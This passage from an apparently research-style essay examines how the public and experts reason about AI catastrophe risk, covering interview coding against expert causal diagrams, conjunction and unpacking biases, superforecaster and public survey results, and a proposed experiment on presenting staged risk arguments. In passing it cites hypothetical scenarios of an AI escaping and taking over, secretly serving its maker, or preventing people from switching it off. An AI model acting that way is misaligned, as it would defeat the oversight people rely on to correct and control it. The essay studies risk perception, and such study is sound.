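Her remark about revenge earns credit under both the premises and MTAIR, because neither requires a particular motive and a vengeful AI would presumably seek power and have aims that conflict with humanity's. The error shows up in the combined diagram only because the researcher had asked the panel about revenge.

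Even this verdict depends on what she meant. Four podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study described a hostile uprising in the style of *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, though not all of the podcast's guests are AI specialists. The interviewer should ask whether she thinks AI would resent people or just have aims that clash with theirs. If she means the second, her statement is not an error.

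The woman mentions none of the analogies at the start of the MTAIR diagram, so MTAIR no longer looks like the most generous model once the researcher counts omissions. Of Carlsmith's six premises, she omits feasibility, alignment difficulty and whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. For the combined diagram, the researcher should count an agreed cause as a gap only if the woman didn't mention it and didn't recognise it when prompted.

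Her score also depends on the scoring rule, even when the diagram stays the same. The next table shows her account scored against the combined diagram in three ways. The first treats every arrow as correct, the second uses only the diagram of the school that sees AI as a tool, and the third counts errors only on agreed points. The scores assume that a narrow majority of the "tool" school thinks people could reverse their dependence on AI.

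| Statement | Status of the link | Every arrow counts | "Tool" school's diagram | Only agreed points count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing and cutting corners | Agreed | Match | Match | Match |
| Revenge | Rejected by nearly all | Error | Error | Error |
| Terrorist's virus | Agreed | Match | Match | Match |
| Forgetting and being stuck | Disputed | Match | Error | Takes a side |
| Switching it off | "Agent" school believes AI could prevent it | Error | Match | Takes a side |
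| Governments step in | Agreed | Match | Match | Match |
| **Errors** | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

She makes two errors under each of the first two rules, but not the same two. A report that gave only the number of errors would not show this.

Her remark about switching AI off has some expert support. Four podcast guests argued that people can manage the risks with oversight and safeguards such as kill switches. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs" averaged 3.4 out of 5 among experts who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Marking her remark as an error would therefore favour one side of the policy debate over AGI.

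If 60 of 100 interviewees said that someone could just switch AI off, the study would report a misconception in 60 per cent of them under the first rule and in none under the last. The researcher should choose the rule before the interviews begin and publish the coded statements with each arrow's status, so that readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the scores.

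## How dividing catastrophe into stages changes people's estimates

Interviewees never need to see the expert diagram, but a communicator who has found out what people get wrong may want to publish it to correct them. The diagram's wide coverage, which helps analysts code interviews, could then mislead the public. A reader may take 20 boxes to mean 20 ways for things to go wrong, and conclude that catastrophe is more likely than the experts think.

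Breaking a catastrophe into parts can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability. Listing many routes to it tends to raise them, which is called the unpacking effect. Asking for the probability of each step in a chain and multiplying the answers tends to lower them. But people who read a chain and estimate the overall probability without calculating it usually overestimate it.

### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

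Two things can't both happen more often than either one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people forget this. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken woman trained in philosophy and deeply concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, a result called the conjunction effect.

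People can also judge an event more likely when it is described with a cause, although the combination cannot be more probable than the event alone. In 1982, students gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Other students gave an average of 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. At a forecasting conference attended mostly by professional analysts, one group gave a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave a 0.47 per cent chance that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland.

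Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who read about a plausible cause naturally think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the chance that both occur. For example, 58 per cent of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake.

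People can make the same error when judging a story about AI. "A company hides a failed safety test, and its AI escapes and takes over" may seem more likely than "an AI takes over", because the hidden test explains the takeover. The effect appears to be strongest when the added cause is plausible but wouldn't have come to mind. If so, a story about killer robots, which people already know from films, might raise estimates less than one about an AI secretly loyal to its maker.

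Expertise in the subject doesn't prevent the error. Physicians made it in 91 per cent of cases when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. Training in statistics helped when the question made the overlap obvious, but 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still answered the Linda problem incorrectly.

### What readers make of a chain with numbers

Adding probabilities to the steps doesn't solve the problem. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people sets of three dials, each with a spinning arrow and a dark sector, and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop in the dark. The table gives the results for sets with three equal sectors.

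| Chance for each dial | Correct chance for all three | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The smaller the correct answer, the larger the factor by which people overestimated it. When asked to colour in the dials themselves, they made the dark sectors too small, again because they didn't realise how quickly the combined probability falls.

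In another version, the dials stood for a landfill leaking chemicals, a person being exposed to them, and that person falling ill. The results were similar, and it made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or someone else. Only about half the participants mostly followed the rule that the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step.

Fischhoff concludes that a chain of likelier events is a poor way to communicate a small probability. Readers who see both the steps and the correct total may not believe that the steps produce that total. Carlsmith's argument presents this contrast, since each of his six estimates is at least 40 per cent but they multiply to about 5 per cent. Unlike the dials, his steps are conditional on one another, so the size of the error could differ.

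### What a list of routes does

A list of routes to catastrophe can mislead people by leaving some out. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this effect with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. They asked mechanics to imagine 100 such cases and divide them among seven branches, such as ignition faults, fuel faults and "all other problems". Other mechanics saw a version without three of the main branches. The cases from those branches belonged under "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have.

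Dividing one branch into two also made that branch seem more important, although extra detail had only a small effect on perceptions overall. A public diagram with three boxes for misalignment and one for misuse might therefore lead people to think misalignment is the greater danger, even if the designer only wanted to explain it more fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect branches missing from a fault tree. The omitted causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be a particular problem for a diagram published in the name of experts.

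Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). People assign probabilities to descriptions of events, they argued, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If *H* is the description someone is judging and *A* is the alternative, the judged probability is:

P(*H*, *A*) = s(*H*) / [s(*H*) + s(*A*)]

The support for a description is how strong the evidence for it seems. Spelling out the cases a description covers generally increases its support, because it reminds people of cases they would have overlooked.

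Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has 9, so the judged probability is 10 per cent. A communicator then replaces the first description with three routes to catastrophe, and people find support of 0.9 for misalignment, 0.7 for misuse and 0.4 for gradual disempowerment. The total support for catastrophe is now 2, and the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent. It rises without any new information about AI, though the three routes may remind people of things they already knew.

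Spelling out how a catastrophe might be avoided lowers people's estimates of its probability. Engineers might find reliable safety methods, governments might restrict dangerous systems, or AI might prove less powerful than expected. If listing these possibilities raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 14, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent when only "no catastrophe" is spelled out and 12.5 per cent when both outcomes are.

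| | Catastrophe in general | Three routes to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **No catastrophe in general** | 10% | 18% |
| **Three ways to avoid catastrophe** | 6.7% | 12.5% |

People might also raise their estimates because they take a researcher's list as a hint about what is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of the participant's phone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

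Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that unpacking can also lower estimates if the listed cases are atypical. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, presumably because the examples drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. Similarly, a list of AI dangers that starts with microscopic killing machines could make catastrophe seem less likely.

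The formula isn't exact either. It implies that people's probability estimates for an event and its opposite always add up to 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below 100 per cent in their experiments.

People may also combine routes poorly even when they know the probability of each. Fischhoff's participants estimated the chance that the arrow on each of 12 dials would stop in the dark part, and then the chance that at least one would. Their average estimate for at least one was 67 per cent, but their own figures for the individual dials implied 99.6 per cent. People may therefore overestimate the total probability when they see a list of routes without numbers, and underestimate it when the list gives a small probability for each route.

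### Whether multiplying many steps lowers the answer

Critics of Carlsmith's method worry about another error, which Soares and others call the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who estimates each step separately may forget to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, as in the example of the response to early failures. People may also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. If the correct estimate for each of six steps is 95 per cent, the probability of all six is 74 per cent, but a cautious person who puts 80 per cent on each step gets 26 per cent.

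The number of steps can largely determine the result. If someone who knows nothing about AI answers 60 per cent to every question, multiplying the answers gives 22 per cent for three steps and 4.7 per cent for six. The six-step figure is close to Carlsmith's original estimate, but he reasoned about each premise and got the same total from his three-premise version.

Avoiding extreme numbers makes a likely catastrophe seem less likely, but it can make a very unlikely one seem more likely. Suppose the correct probability is 95 per cent for each of five steps and 1 per cent for the other, which multiply to 0.8 per cent. A person who writes 80 per cent for each of the five and 10 per cent for the other gets 3.3 per cent, about four times too much.

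Defenders of staging reply that it reveals unlikely steps that people overlook. Someone might give AI takeover a 20 per cent chance overall, then realise when she considers the steps that she gives a necessary one only 5 per cent. Her two estimates can't both be right. The experiments on conjunctions support this defence. If people tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, a lower calculated total may mean that the direct estimate was too high, rather than that the calculation is biased.

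A researcher can check for both errors by asking people to estimate the steps and the total separately, then to explain any difference. The researcher could also ask about the conditions for survival, because the same caution could then make survival seem too unlikely.

### The superforecasters' two answers

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises gives 0.2 per cent, whereas their direct estimate was 1 per cent. We would expect this gap if multiplying many steps produces answers that are too low, but it could also arise without any bias.

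Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two premises, and each one's overall estimate is exactly the product of their own two answers.

| | Premise A | Premise B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Eve | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Fay | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The medians for the premises multiply to 4 per cent, but the median overall estimate is 9 per cent. If Fay had answered 80 per cent to both premises, the medians would multiply to 64 per cent and the median overall estimate would still be 9 per cent. The product of the medians can therefore be lower or higher than the median overall estimate, even when everyone is perfectly consistent.

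The direct estimate might also be too high. A forecaster who considers a scenario very unlikely may write 1 per cent because it is the smallest whole number above zero, without considering a smaller figure such as 0.2 per cent.

A better test is to compare the product of each person's stage estimates with their direct estimate of the overall risk. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the two differed and in which direction, and published their individual forecasts. Among Carlsmith's outside reviewers, Kokotajlo gave answers to the six premises that multiply to about 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. This fits the objection, unless his overall figure included catastrophes that don't meet all six premises. The two figures are close for the other eight reviewers who answered every premise, but some of them may have calculated their overall figure by multiplying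 their answers.

### What surveys of lay audiences show

The public arm of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of its specialists.

| | Any extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI |
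|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Public, answering in per cent | 5% | 2% |
| Public, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey of the same sample. Participants first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby will become president of the United States. They then gave their own estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 600,000 times lower than before.

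The format and the examples changed together, so either could have caused the drop. People who see a percentage may think of the range from 1 to 99, while people who have just read about lightning may think of odds in the millions. Still, the change was far larger than any error Fischhoff found with his dials. We would learn almost nothing about the effect of staging from an experiment that asked about the whole catastrophe in per cent and about the steps in odds.

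The median for AI stayed at a similar fraction of the median for all causes, two-fifths in the first survey and half in the second. The graduates may have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger but no stable view of how large the danger was. A researcher could therefore ask people to compare routes to catastrophe instead of giving each a probability.

Specialists' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI but 2116 for the full automation of human labour, although the two sound like much the same achievement.

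Nobody knows which format gives the more accurate answer for very small risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, explains why this is hard to test. If people forecast a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none will happen, so nobody learns whether 1 per cent or one in a million was the better answer. The organisers' research aims, listed in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, include finding better ways to ask for such forecasts.

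The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of hearing an argument. In March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. A moderator then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute discussion with him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after the event.

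The 89 people chose among seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, to 56.9 per cent, and 54 people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

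The results suggest that an hour of argument can change newcomers' answers, at least immediately afterwards. There was no comparison group, so the results don't show whether reading a chain of premises would have changed the same people's answers as much. Some people may also have felt they were expected to show more concern. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors.

The answer ranges would be unsuitable for studying small risks. The lowest was "under 5 per cent", so a change from 4 per cent to 1 in 30 million would not have shown up. Six of the seven ranges were above 5 per cent, which may also have suggested that higher answers were normal.

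### An experiment on staged breakdowns

Neither survey compared an account of AI catastrophe divided into stages with an undivided one. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning people to four groups.

| Group | What people see | What earlier research suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | A short text about AI, without causes of catastrophe | The baseline |
| Chain | Carlsmith's steps in plain words, each with a probability to fill in | A product below the baseline, but a direct estimate above it |
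| Routes | Misalignment, misuse, gradual disempowerment and "any other way", each with a probability to fill in | Separate answers that add up to more than the baseline |
| Diagram | The combined diagram without numbers | Unclear, since it lists routes and also tells causal stories |

Everyone would then estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by 2100. The chain group should answer before seeing the product of its figures, so the researcher can measure the two effects separately. The routes group should estimate the chance that each route will be the main cause. Otherwise, people who expect two routes to operate together could correctly give answers that add up to more than their estimate for the catastrophe as a whole.

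The four texts should take about equally long to read, because spending longer on the subject might itself raise concern. Within each group, half the people should answer in per cent and half in odds, and both halves should see the same examples or none. The researcher would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation).

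The researcher should also ask everyone how a catastrophe could happen and what might prevent it. The diagram would be a success if it helped people name more causes and precautions, even if their estimates stayed the same. Half the diagram group could see a version without the misuse branch, to test whether readers notice that it is missing. If these people mention terrorists and dictators less often than the group that saw no diagram, the incomplete diagram has made them overlook a real danger.

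The experiment would show how each presentation changes people's answers, but not which answer is closest to the truth.

### Choosing what to show the public

The best presentation depends on what the communicator wants readers to learn.

| Presentation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A range of expert estimates | Readers don't have to combine probabilities | It explains no causes and suggests no precautions |
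| A chain with numbers | Readers can find the step they doubt | They will probably overestimate the total if they judge it by eye |
| A list of routes | It corrects the idea that there is only one danger | It may raise estimates, and readers may forget routes that aren't listed |
| A single story | It is easy to follow and remember | It can seem likelier than its own ending |
| A diagram without numbers | It shows how causes connect and where people could step in | A crowded diagram may suggest that catastrophe is likely |

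A small diagram without numbers is the most promising way to correct the public's beliefs about causes. It needn't include everything in the expert model. If interviews show that people overlook competition between companies, the diagram could show how competition affects safety testing and what a law on testing would change. It should give each route to catastrophe a similar amount of detail, include ways to prevent it, and have a visible box for causes it leaves out.

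Readers will still want to know how likely a catastrophe is, so the communicator can give the range of expert estimates, in both per cent and odds, and explain that the experts disagree. A website could also let readers work through a chain of steps. It should ask for their overall estimate first, then multiply their estimates for the steps and invite them to reconsider whichever of the two totals they trust less.
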